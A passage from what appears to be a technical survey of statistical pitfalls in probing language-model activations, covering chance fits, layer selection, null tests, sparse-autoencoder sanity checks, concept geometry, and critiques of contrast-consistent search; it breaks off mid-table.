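The difference of means doesn't search for a separating hyperplane, but it also fits chance. Draw N points from a bell curve with variance 1 in each of d dimensions, and label a random half of them "true". In each dimension, the two group means differ by a random amount with variance 2/N + 2/N = 4/N. The squared distance between the means is therefore about 4d/N. The standard deviation within each group along this direction is still 1, so

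d′ ≈ 2√(d/N)

The groups separate because each example helps set the direction used to score it. Vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, so the other examples mostly add noise to an example's score, while its own contribution shifts the score by √(d/N) towards its group's side.

The table gives results on the training data for random labels in 4,096 dimensions. The middle three columns are for the difference of means, and the last is for the best possible hyperplane.

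| Examples | d-prime | AUROC | Accuracy | Widest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.1 | 1.00 | 100% | 4.4 |
| 2,000 | 2.9 | 0.98 | 92% | 1.06 |
| 20,000 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 67% | not separable |

On new examples, the expected d-prime is 0, the expected AUROC is 0.5 and the expected accuracy is 50% in every row.

Now suppose that the labels are genuine and that truth moves the two groups δ apart along one axis. The difference of means then combines the real shift with the same random one:

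- On the training examples, d′ ≈ √(δ² + 4d/N).
- On new examples, d′ ≈ δ² / √(δ² + 4d/N).

With δ = 2 and 200 examples, d-prime on the training data is 9.3, barely above the 9.1 obtained with coin-toss labels. On new examples it is only 0.43, because the estimated direction has a cosine of just 0.22 with the correct axis, which would give a d-prime of 2. With 2,000 examples, the cosine rises to 0.57 and d-prime on new examples to 1.15. A weak held-out result from a small dataset is therefore poor evidence that the concept is absent.

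### Uneven activations

These figures assume equal variance in every dimension, and real activations are far from that. When the variances λᵢ along the principal components are unequal, repeating the calculation gives the same formula with d replaced by the participation ratio:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The effective dimension equals the number of dimensions, d, when all the variances are equal, and 1 when a single component holds all the variance. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, measured it in small language models with 768-dimensional activations. It fell to about 10 in the middle layers and rose to 70 or more at the last layer. With 200 random labels, the difference of means would have a d-prime of roughly 0.4 in the middle layers and 1.2 at the last layer, compared with 3.9 if all 768 dimensions had equal variance.

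Massive activations can push the participation ratio lower still. If one component holds 90% of the variance, the ratio is at most 1.2.

Uneven variance does much less to stop a trained probe from fitting random labels. Shrinking an axis a hundredfold doesn't affect whether a labelling is separable, because the probe can multiply its weight on that axis by a hundred. Gerace and colleagues find that, as regularisation (a penalty on large weights) approaches zero, the training loss on random labels stops depending on the data's covariance. With a substantial penalty, the loss does depend on the covariance. On the same activations, a difference of means may therefore fit random labels only slightly while an unpenalised logistic probe fits them perfectly, so training accuracies from the two methods aren't comparable.

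### What held-out testing repairs

Testing a probe on new examples exposes chance fits, because a direction fitted to coin-toss labels can't predict new coin tosses better than chance. This works only if the test examples are independent of the training examples. If both sets contain paraphrases of the same statements, a probe can memorise arbitrary labels in training and still score well on the test.

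*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how few random dimensions one can project the activations onto and still separate the two groups. This measure needs no held-out data. By Cover's theorem, 2,000 points with random labels need about 1,000 dimensions to be separable. If the true and false statements remained separable in 50 random dimensions, chance would not be a plausible explanation.

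Neither check helps with a confound that the training and test data share, and a random split leaves the confound in both. Suppose that truth separates the groups by 2 standard deviations, and that every true statement is also the more probable text, which separates them by another 2 along a perpendicular axis. With plenty of training data, the confound raises d-prime on new statements from the same source from 2 to √8, or about 2.8, and AUROC from 0.92 to 0.98.

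### Choosing the best layer

Researchers usually train a probe at every layer, and often at several token positions, and report the best one. The best of many noisy results is higher than a typical result even when there is nothing to find. With 100 test examples and random labels, accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around 50%. The best of 32 independent probes would average about 60%, and the best of 320 (32 layers at 10 positions) about 64%. At the usual 5% significance level, at least one of the 32 would look significant 81% of the time.

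Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so their results are correlated and the real inflation is smaller. It also shrinks as the test set grows. With 2,000 test examples, the best of 32 would average only about 52%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a deliberate example of such a search. It runs 300 film-review sentences through a copy of the language model BERT with random weights, then correlates every principal component of the activations at every layer with the sentences' sentiment. Some of the correlations fall below p = 0.05. According to the paper, none should survive a correction for the number of comparisons.

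Measuring accuracy on a third set of data removes this bias. Gao and colleagues train on 64% of the examples, choose the layer on another 16% and measure accuracy on the remaining 20%. Their method averages 86.6% at the chosen layers and 81.9% across all layers. They did not use the test examples to choose the layer, so the gap reflects a real difference between layers.

However, choosing a layer by accuracy may favour a confound over the concept. In the early layers Marks and Tegmark studied, true and false statements about cities separated cleanly, but adding "not" to the statements reversed the direction of separation. Accuracy on the statements without "not" gives no reason to prefer a later layer where both sets separate in the same direction.

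### Information and ease of extraction

Even an accuracy free of chance and selection may mean less than it seems to. People often take high accuracy to show that a layer contains information about the concept. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that the layer was bound to contain it. Let S be the input text, R the activations at all its positions and T the label. The argument runs as follows:

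1. The model computes R from S without adding any randomness. Processing a variable cannot add information about something else, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S), where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another.
2. Different texts produce different activations. In principle, then, one could recover S from R, and the same rule gives I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R).
3. Therefore I(T; R) = I(T; S), and the activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the text does.

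The text of the statement "The city of Tokyo is in Poland" determines that it is false, so in this sense the activations at every layer contain its truth value, even if the model has never learned where Tokyo is.

Pimentel and colleagues assume the second premise because texts are countable and vectors are not, so an exact coincidence is very unlikely. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved a version of it for decoder-only transformers, the type used in current chatbots. If the model's components are smooth and its initial weights are random, different prompts have different final activations at the last token with probability one, and this remains true after any finite number of gradient-descent steps. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each model they tested and found no pair with the same activation.

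The argument applies only to the activations at all positions together, whereas a concept direction usually comes from one position. Before the first layer, the vector at one position represents only its own token, so it can lack information from the rest of the text. Once attention has brought in the earlier tokens, the result of Nikolaou and colleagues makes it unlikely that any information about them is missing entirely.

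If the information is always there, a probe's accuracy must measure how easily a certain kind of probe can extract the label from a certain amount of data. For example, Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much more BERT's activations reveal about a word's part of speech than the word's fastText vector, which is the same in every context. The true difference can't be negative, but their estimate was negative in six of eleven languages because the probes were imperfect and had limited training data. They conclude that researchers should define and measure ease of extraction, but they don't attempt it themselves.

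A label is easy for a linear probe to read if a single weighted sum of the activations is enough to predict it. This matters because a later layer could compute the same sum. High held-out accuracy therefore supports the claim that truth, or something correlated with it, is easy to read from the activations, but it doesn't establish that any later layer reads it.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a measure of ease in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, a month before that argument appeared. If Alice has the activations and their labels, and Bob has only the activations, the measure is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to know every label.

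In the simpler of their two methods, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first N₁ labels cost one bit each if there are two classes. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on those labels and use the probes' predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

L = N₁ − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ), summed over the examples after the first block,

where p comes from the probe trained on the preceding blocks. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong one is expensive.

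This addresses the problem that Cover's theorem raises. With 2,000 coin-toss labels, the probe fits every block it was trained on but still can't predict the next one, so the code takes at least 2,000 bits on average. Code length also distinguishes between probes that end up equally accurate. Suppose one probe gives each label a probability of 0.5 for the first 100 of 2,000 examples, and gives every correct label 0.95 after that. Its code takes about 240 bits, compared with about 1,070 for a probe that needs 1,000 examples to reach the same level.

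Voita and Titov tested the idea on part-of-speech tags and on a control task, in which every word has a randomly chosen tag. Using the bottom layer of ELMo, an earlier language model, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%). But their second method, which includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave a description length of 267 kilobits for the random tags and 163 for the real ones. At this layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of ten probe designs, while description length was shorter for the real tags for all ten.

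Description length accounts for both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it, and it reveals memorisation. But the model's later layers may not use a label that is easy for a probe to learn. A short code can also come from a confound. If text probability is easier to extract than truth and the two are correlated in the data, the probe will learn probability, and the code for the "truth" labels will be short.

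### Two concepts with the same labels

Accuracy, AUROC, d-prime, margin and description length are all functions f(H, y) of the activations H and the labels y. If every text in the training and test sets has the same label for "true" as for "probable", then y is the same for both concepts, and so is f(H, y). A better classifier changes f and a different layer changes H, but both concepts still get the same score. Adding texts helps only if some of them have different labels for the two concepts.

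Real concepts rarely coincide perfectly, but a small disagreement between them has little effect on overall accuracy. If two concepts disagree on 2% of the test examples, a classifier's accuracies for them can differ by at most 2 points. If those concepts are truth and probability, a direction that is 97% accurate for truth is at least 95% accurate for probability.

On the examples where truth and probability disagree, a direction that tracks truth perfectly gets every label right, and one that tracks probability perfectly gets every label wrong. These examples are 2% of the test set, or 40 out of 2,000, which is enough to tell the two directions apart. A researcher who suspects a particular confound can therefore collect more texts where it disagrees with the concept, and several groups have built such datasets. This doesn't help with a confound that nobody has thought of, because no one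 knows which texts to collect.

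## Tests against random networks, shuffled labels and random directions

A statistic is hard to interpret without knowing what the same procedure returns when the claimed structure is absent. A null test measures this by running the procedure on a null model, such as a network with random weights or a dataset with shuffled labels. The resulting baseline can be far above the 50% expected from random guessing, and it depends on what the researcher randomises.

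| Null | What the researcher randomises | What a result above the null indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Which example has which label | The activations predict the labels better than chance |
| Control task | The label of each word, kept the same wherever the word appears | The probe does better than it can by memorising arbitrary labels for words |
| Re-initialised network | All the weights | Training contributed to the result |
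| Randomised blocks | The attention and MLP weights, but not the token embeddings | The trained layers add to what the embeddings contain |
| Random directions | The direction | This direction separates the groups better than a typical one |

Embeddings here are the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before its first layer.

### Computing the p-value

Suppose a researcher runs the procedure on B null models. The Monte Carlo p-value is

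p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

If the null hypothesis is true, the observed result is one more draw from the same distribution as the B null results, so its chance of exceeding all of them is at most 1/(B + 1). Adding 1 to the count includes the observed result among the draws. Without the added 1, a researcher who ran 20 nulls and saw none as large as the observed result would report p = 0.

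The test is valid for any B, but a small B limits how small p can be. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses 20 shuffles per category, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and a result must exceed all 20 to be significant. Dividing 0.05 by 32 to correct for a search over 32 layers would require at least 639 shuffles. In a least-squares probe, though not a logistic one, the predictions are linear in the labels, so each new shuffle takes only one matrix-vector product. *Excess Separability* (2026) estimates that 1,000 such shuffles at 24 layers take seconds on a laptop.

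### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the control task that Voita and Titov later used to test description length. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random, so "dog" might be tagged as a verb in every sentence. A probe can learn this task only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Because words recur, the memorised tags also help on new sentences, which isn't true of labels shuffled example by example.

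They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

| ELMo layer and probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| First layer, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Second layer, linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layer, linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The nonlinear probe gains 0.1 points on the real tags but is much better at memorising random ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6, with accuracy at 97.2%. Dropout, then the most popular way of constraining probes, didn't raise selectivity.

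The untrained layer in the last row sits on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. Probes on ELMo's second layer are only 0.3 points more accurate than probes on this untrained layer. Hewitt and Liang argue that the second layer adds more than this difference suggests, because its probes have less access to word identity and must rely on something else that ELMo learned. That is plausible, but the untrained layer already has a selectivity of 20.6. Trained word vectors probably place nouns near other nouns, which makes real tags easier to learn than random ones even for a probe that uses only word identity.

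Pimentel and colleagues object to the design of the control task. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag, and the task doesn't resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity misleads. Its method, which prompts the language model itself to supply the tag, reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. The model's activations can contribute too, because they identify the word, which is most of what the control task requires.

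A probe that detects text probability can be just as selective as one that detects truth. Barez and colleagues therefore overstate what selectivity shows when they write in their survey that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

Control tasks are more informative when they target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into a run without that reasoning. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can recognise positions. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the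 same position, so position remains as predictive as before. Position alone can't explain the probes' performance, because all 50 probes at the main layers beat the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Shuffled labels

Shuffling all the labels is a simpler test, but researchers often conclude too much from it. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trains probes in 13 models to distinguish three states of the evidence available for answering a question. Accuracy is between 69% and 91% with the real labels and averages 33.2% with shuffled ones. The paper concludes that the probes depend on meaningful labels and aren't just separating arbitrary classes. This follows only if labels count as meaningful even when the probes predict them from some other property that correlates with them.

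*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion. Its probes predict whether a model's answers to medical questions are correct, and shuffling the labels reduced AUROC from between 0.71 and 0.77 to an average of 0.488. The paper infers that the probe reads correctness, "not spurious structure in the hidden states". But AUROC would also fall to about 0.5 if the model were right more often on short questions and the probe read only question length, because shuffling breaks the link between length and correctness too.

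The same experiment shows why researchers who choose a probe's layer by its score must repeat that search with shuffled labels to get a fair baseline. The shuffled-label score of 0.488 is an average over all layers. At each model's best layer, shuffled labels averaged 0.54 to 0.58, depending on question style, and one model reached 0.622.

The null test must also repeat the step that fits the direction. In the earlier example with 200 coin-toss labels, the difference of means had a d-prime of 9.1 on its own training data. If the researcher keeps that direction and only reshuffles the labels of its scores, d-prime averages about 0. The observed 9.1 exceeds every shuffled value, so meaningless labels get the smallest possible p-value. Refitting the direction after each shuffle would give a d-prime of about 9.1 every time.

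*The Granularity Axis* (2026) reports both versions of the shuffle test for a direction that orders 75 social roles from small-scale to large-scale. The evidence for the ordering was strong when the direction stayed fixed across 20,000 shuffles, and weaker when the researchers rebuilt it after each shuffle. Neither version can test explained variance, because PCA on the role vectors doesn't use the labels and so gives the same PC1 after any shuffle. That test requires changing the activations, for instance by using an untrained network, as in the Pythia-160M comparison above.

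Shuffling is valid only if the labels are exchangeable, meaning that every rearrangement is equally likely under the null hypothesis. Paraphrases violate this because they share a label. Suppose a dataset has 100 facts with 20 near-identical phrasings each. Shuffling the labels of the 2,000 statements individually gives a null accuracy with a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points, so 54% would look highly significant. But only 100 labels are independent, and the correct standard deviation is closer to 5 points. Shuffling labels between facts, so that all 20 phrasings of a fact still share one label, avoids this error.

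### Networks with random weights

Shuffled labels can't show whether a network learned anything, because even an untrained network passes along information about its input. Comparing the trained network with randomly weighted ones tests for learning directly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. Because it didn't correct for multiple comparisons, a standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. *Dead Salmons* applies the p-value above to three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each.

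In the first, linear probes predict the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from BERT's activations, averaged over each sentence. Probes at every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but the test could not distinguish trained BERT from its re-initialised copies at any layer. Probes can work on a random network because it still gives "terrible" a consistent vector. The average over a sentence therefore depends on which words are in it, and a probe can learn which words go with bad reviews. The gap between trained and random networks grew in later layers, so a larger experiment might detect a difference there.

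The second task is part-of-speech tagging on 500 sentences, again in BERT. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, and only those layers were significantly better than the re-initialised networks. The paper cautions that the other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. A layer fails the test when the experiment detects no improvement over a random network, but the model could still use the information that layer inherits from the embeddings.

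The third task predicts the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. Here the researchers randomised only the transformer blocks and kept the trained embeddings. R², the share of the variation in coordinates that the probe predicts, was already about 0.45 in the embeddings. Passing the embeddings through randomised blocks lowered R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the randomised ones.

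That figure doesn't show how large the improvement is, because the standard deviation measures how much the random networks differ from one another. If they all score nearly the same, a small improvement can be many standard deviations. The paper calls the improvement slight. The p-value doesn't show its size either, because with 100 nulls it can't fall below 0.0099, however large the improvement is.

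The two kinds of random network test different things. If the researchers had randomised the embeddings too, the 0.45 would have counted, correctly, as a product of training. They kept the embeddings, so their comparison measures only what the later layers add. Neither comparison shows that the model represents geography as such, because place names often reveal a language, and a model that has learned to recognise Polish spelling can place a town roughly without representing its coordinates.

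*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists random rotations of the activations as a null that takes little compute. They are unsuitable for most of the statistics here. Rotation leaves accuracy, AUROC, d-prime and explained variance unchanged, because the extracted direction rotates with the activations. Every null result would equal the observed one, and p would be 1. Rotation is useful for testing claims about individual neurons, because it does change their activations.

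### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Interpretable-looking features can appear in random networks even when nobody specifies a concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation of the feature based on texts that activated it. The model then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in other texts were the ones where the feature was active. AUROC measures how well these judgements separated correctly marked texts from incorrectly marked ones.

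Trained and randomised networks had similar scores in the larger models, but the gap was wider in the smallest model. When the researchers kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise at every occurrence, scores fell to near chance. So the scores seem to depend on the network giving each token a consistent vector, which a randomised network also does.

The features themselves did differ when Heap and colleagues measured how widely each one's activity was spread over different tokens. In randomised networks, features tended to respond to one token or a few at every depth. In trained networks, they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. A feature for the word "Poland" and a feature for geographical error could both get good explanation scores, but only the second would suggest much about what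 the model had learned. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't establish that SAEs have found learned computation, and they don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

A null can also keep the trained network and randomise part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) constrained either the feature directions or their activation patterns to random values. These baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

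Some metrics do distinguish trained SAEs from random baselines. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations, using images that people have labelled with concepts. Scores based on matching features to those labels dropped sharply for the untrained SAE and the random activations, but another metric, MS, barely changed. A null test can therefore help researchers choose a statistic before they use it as evidence that a direction is real.

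### Random directions

A researcher can also compare a concept direction with random ones, but this test is easy to pass. Suppose true and false statements differ by 2 standard deviations along one axis of a 4,096-dimensional space with equal variance in every direction. A random direction then typically has a d-prime of 2/√4096, or about 0.03. A direction with an AUROC of only 0.55 would beat nearly all random directions.

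Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so some researchers draw random directions from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses such directions in an intervention experiment, but describes shuffling the labels as the stricter test because it repeats the whole fitting procedure. Matching the covariance can also weaken the comparison. If a massive activation gives the first principal component (PC1) 97% of the variance, most of the random directions point almost along PC1, so the concept direction is effectively compared with PC1 alone.

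### Geometry that nonsense concepts share

Some claims concern how several directions relate to one another, and these need nulls too. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. They used the unembedding vectors of Gemma and LLaMA-3, after whitening, a transformation that makes the variance equal in every direction. They predicted that a parent concept is perpendicular to the difference between its child and itself:

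ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)) = 0

They also predicted that categories such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a polytope, for example a triangle. Both patterns appeared in the models.

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post by 7vik, ran the same code on made-up categories, including one with words like "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". The nonsense categories also formed polytopes and showed the same right angles. Emotions did too, and 7vik objected that joy and sadness were perpendicular when one would expect them to point in opposite directions. A later version of the critique, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, calls the original results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

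A short calculation shows why meaningless groups of words pass the test. Suppose whitening makes the word vectors perpendicular with length 1, and each concept is estimated as the average of its words' vectors. If there are n animals, ℓ(animal) has squared length 1/n. Its dot product with the average of any subset of those animals is also 1/n. The difference between these two values is exactly zero whatever the words mean, as long as the child's words all belong to the parent. The polytope test is even easier to pass, since any three points that don't lie on one line form a triangle.

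One of the original authors replied under the post, agreeing that the first version lacked baselines and pointing to new ones in a revised paper. One baseline replaced the parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosine was far from zero. Park and colleagues take this to show that high dimensionality alone does not explain the right angles. But an unrelated replacement is bound to give a cosine far from zero, because it is compared with a difference from which it has itself been subtracted. If an unrelated vector q is perpendicular to the child c and equally long, then q · (c − q) is −‖q‖² and the cosine is −0.71.

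Their other control, which is much better, randomly reassigned the vectors to words. This destroys the vectors' meaning but leaves every mammal word in the set of animal words. The right angles remained, as the calculation predicts. They then estimated each concept from its own random 70% of words, so that the child's words were no longer all in the parent's sample. The cosine moved to around −0.2 with the reassigned vectors but stayed near zero with the real ones. The idealised calculation gives −0.24 for a child with half as many words as its parent.

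The real vectors pass because words in a category share a component, so leaving out 30% of them hardly changes the average. A separate test supports this. Park and colleagues held some words out of the estimate, and those words projected onto the concept vector about as strongly as the words used to build it. The effect disappeared when they shuffled the vectors. 7vik called the new shuffling controls much better, but remained concerned about what the whitened geometry means for steering. The author also replied that the plot of joy and sadness was drawn without an estimated joy vector, and that the two need not be opposites, because some contexts make both words more likely.

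The polytopes remain weaker evidence, because a commenter also got them from random tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. The corners of those polytopes were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories, so a test of the distances might detect a difference that isn't visible in the shape alone.

Structure that survives a well-designed shuffle can still have a simple explanation. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds that hierarchical geometry in language models is "real and robust", but derives it from how often words appear near one another in text. The same geometry appears in word2vec, a much simpler method for learning word vectors.

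### Why a confound passes

Suppose a probe labelled "truth" tracks how probable a text is, with a held-out AUROC of 0.92. Shuffling the labels lowers the AUROC to 0.5. The probe does badly on a control task that gives each country a random label. Re-initialised networks score much lower than the trained model because they haven't learned which texts are probable. Random directions barely separate the groups. The probe therefore gets the smallest possible p-value in every test, even though its label is wrong.

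Each of these nulls lacks both the concept and the confound, so beating them supports the first of the four claims, that there is structure beyond chance. Comparisons with random weights can also show that training produced the structure or that the later layers strengthened it. They can't identify what the structure represents, because training can produce a representation of text probability as well as one of truth.

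Shuffling within groups is a partial exception. *Learning to Read Out* shuffles word categories only among tokens with similar frequency, length, vector norm and type, so those properties predict the shuffled categories about as well as the real ones. A researcher could likewise shuffle truth labels only among equally probable statements. This works only if the researcher has measured the confound and the concept varies within the groups. If every probable statement in the dataset is true and every improbable one is false, shuffling within groups changes no labels, so every null result equals the observed one and p is 1.

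## Planted-feature experiments on finding a model's knowledge without labels

A confound can pass every null test, so some researchers plant one and check whether an extraction method finds it. For example, they append a random word to each text and see whether the method's direction sorts the texts by truth or by the word. Most of these experiments concern contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding a truth direction without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They avoided labels because people can't always judge whether a model's answer is true, and a model trained on their judgements may learn to repeat their mistakes.

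### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS starts from yes-or-no questions whose answers the researcher doesn't need to know.

1. Answer each question both ways. "Is Tokyo in Japan?" gives one text that ends in "Yes" (x⁺) and one that ends in "No" (x⁻).
2. Record the activation at the last token of each text. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from the "No" texts.
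3. Train a linear probe that turns each centred activation into a probability p that the text is true.
4. Average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and answer "Yes" if the result is above 0.5.

Step 2 removes the difference between the words "Yes" and "No", which would otherwise be the most obvious contrast. Centring removed the concept itself in repeng, but here each difference is "Yes" minus "No" rather than true minus false. If "Yes" is correct for half of the questions, truth adds to half of the differences and subtracts from the rest, so its average contribution is zero and centring does not remove it.

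The probe minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over the questions:

L_consistency = [p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always outputs 0.5 also has zero consistency loss, but its confidence loss is 0.25. To bring both losses near zero, the probe must give one text a probability near 0 and the other a probability near 1.

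Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to fit this pattern. Formality, for instance, should not fit, because a formally worded question stays formal whichever answer follows, so a formality probe would give both texts a high probability or both a low one.

The losses don't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher test accuracy, which requires labels. They also describe a way to choose without labels, which is to take two statements that fall on opposite sides and join them with "and". One of the two must be false, so the joined statement is false, and the side it falls on is the false side.

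"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets, leaving one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. One test put absurd questions and answers before the real question. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This could mean that CCS recovers knowledge the model's answers don't reflect. But a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect on the models, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

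### Any yes-or-no feature can have zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the losses don't single out truth. Let f be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q, and define a probe by

p(x⁺) = f(q), p(x⁻) = 1 − f(q)

The consistency loss is zero because the two outputs add up to one, and the confidence loss is zero because one of the outputs is always 0. The averaged score in step 4 is f(q), so the probe's answers are the values of f.

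In this example with four questions, f is 1 if the question mentions Tokyo and 0 otherwise. Each cell in the last two columns gives p(x⁺) and then p(x⁻).

| Question | Correct answer | Truth probe | Tokyo probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Tokyo in Japan? | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is Tokyo in Poland? | No | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Warsaw in Poland? | Yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is Warsaw in Japan? | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

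Both probes have a total loss of zero, but the Tokyo probe is right only half the time. All 16 ways to assign 0 or 1 to four questions have zero loss.

A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Replacing both outputs p for a question with 1 − p reverses the answer. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency loss is 0.01 either way. The original confidence loss changes from 0.04 to 0.01 because it is small only when an output is near 0. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use a symmetric version that is also small when an output is near 1, and it gives 0.01 in both cases. With this correction, any probe can be changed to give any other set of answers at the same loss.

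Farquhar and colleagues note that the theorems don't guarantee that a linear probe can express such a rule or that training will find it. By Cover's theorem, a linear probe can fit almost any rule on a small enough training set. Testing on held-out questions would reveal a probe that had only fit its training set, but not one that had learned a feature present in every text.

### Banana, Shed and Alice

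To see what CCS learns in practice, Farquhar and colleagues ran it with 50 random initialisations on three models: Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions. They compared it with PCA on the pair differences and with k-means, which split the differences into two clusters.

Their first experiment used film reviews from the IMDb dataset, with "positive" and "negative" in place of "Yes" and "No". They appended "Banana" to both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. With Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy on sentiment. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the appended word instead. Many of the CCS probes did too, with 100% accuracy, and they differed from the other CCS probes only in their initial weights.

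The planted word wasn't always the most prominent feature. On DBpedia, a dataset for classifying texts by topic, the correct answer was more prominent in Chinchilla, and PCA and k-means still did well. The planted words also affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than the other models.

The second experiment added a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", chosen at random for each review. The unsupervised methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion. T5-FLAN-XXL showed the effect clearly only when the prompt stated the opinion five times. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probes may not track anyone's beliefs, since they could be detecting whether Alice's word matches the final word.

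In a third experiment, the prompt only implied Alice's opinion on the text in question. Its worked examples described Alice as an anti-capitalist who gives the wrong topic whenever a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies, while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer, as did all the methods on T5-FLAN-XXL, so the evidence that these methods can pick up an opinion is weaker when the opinion is only implied.

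Finally, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the prompt template on TruthfulQA. Telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally raised accuracy, especially for PCA and k-means, whether or not the prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith". The differences between prompts were less systematic in the other two models.

Logistic regression with labels worked well in all these experiments, but Farquhar and colleagues reported its accuracy on the training data. On DBpedia with T5-11B, the unsupervised methods were near chance while logistic regression solved the task. They conclude that the answer was linearly encoded but not prominent enough for the other methods to find. Training accuracy is poor evidence that the answer was linearly encoded, because a probe can reach 100% on random labels.

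In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiments on other models and tested on separate examples. The table shows accuracy on the correct answers for Mistral-7B. The template experiment used CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements. "Clustered" refers to a remedy that the next subsection explains.

| Experiment | CCS | PCA | CCS, clustered | PCA, clustered | Logistic regression |
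|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 51% | 77% | 81% | 94% |
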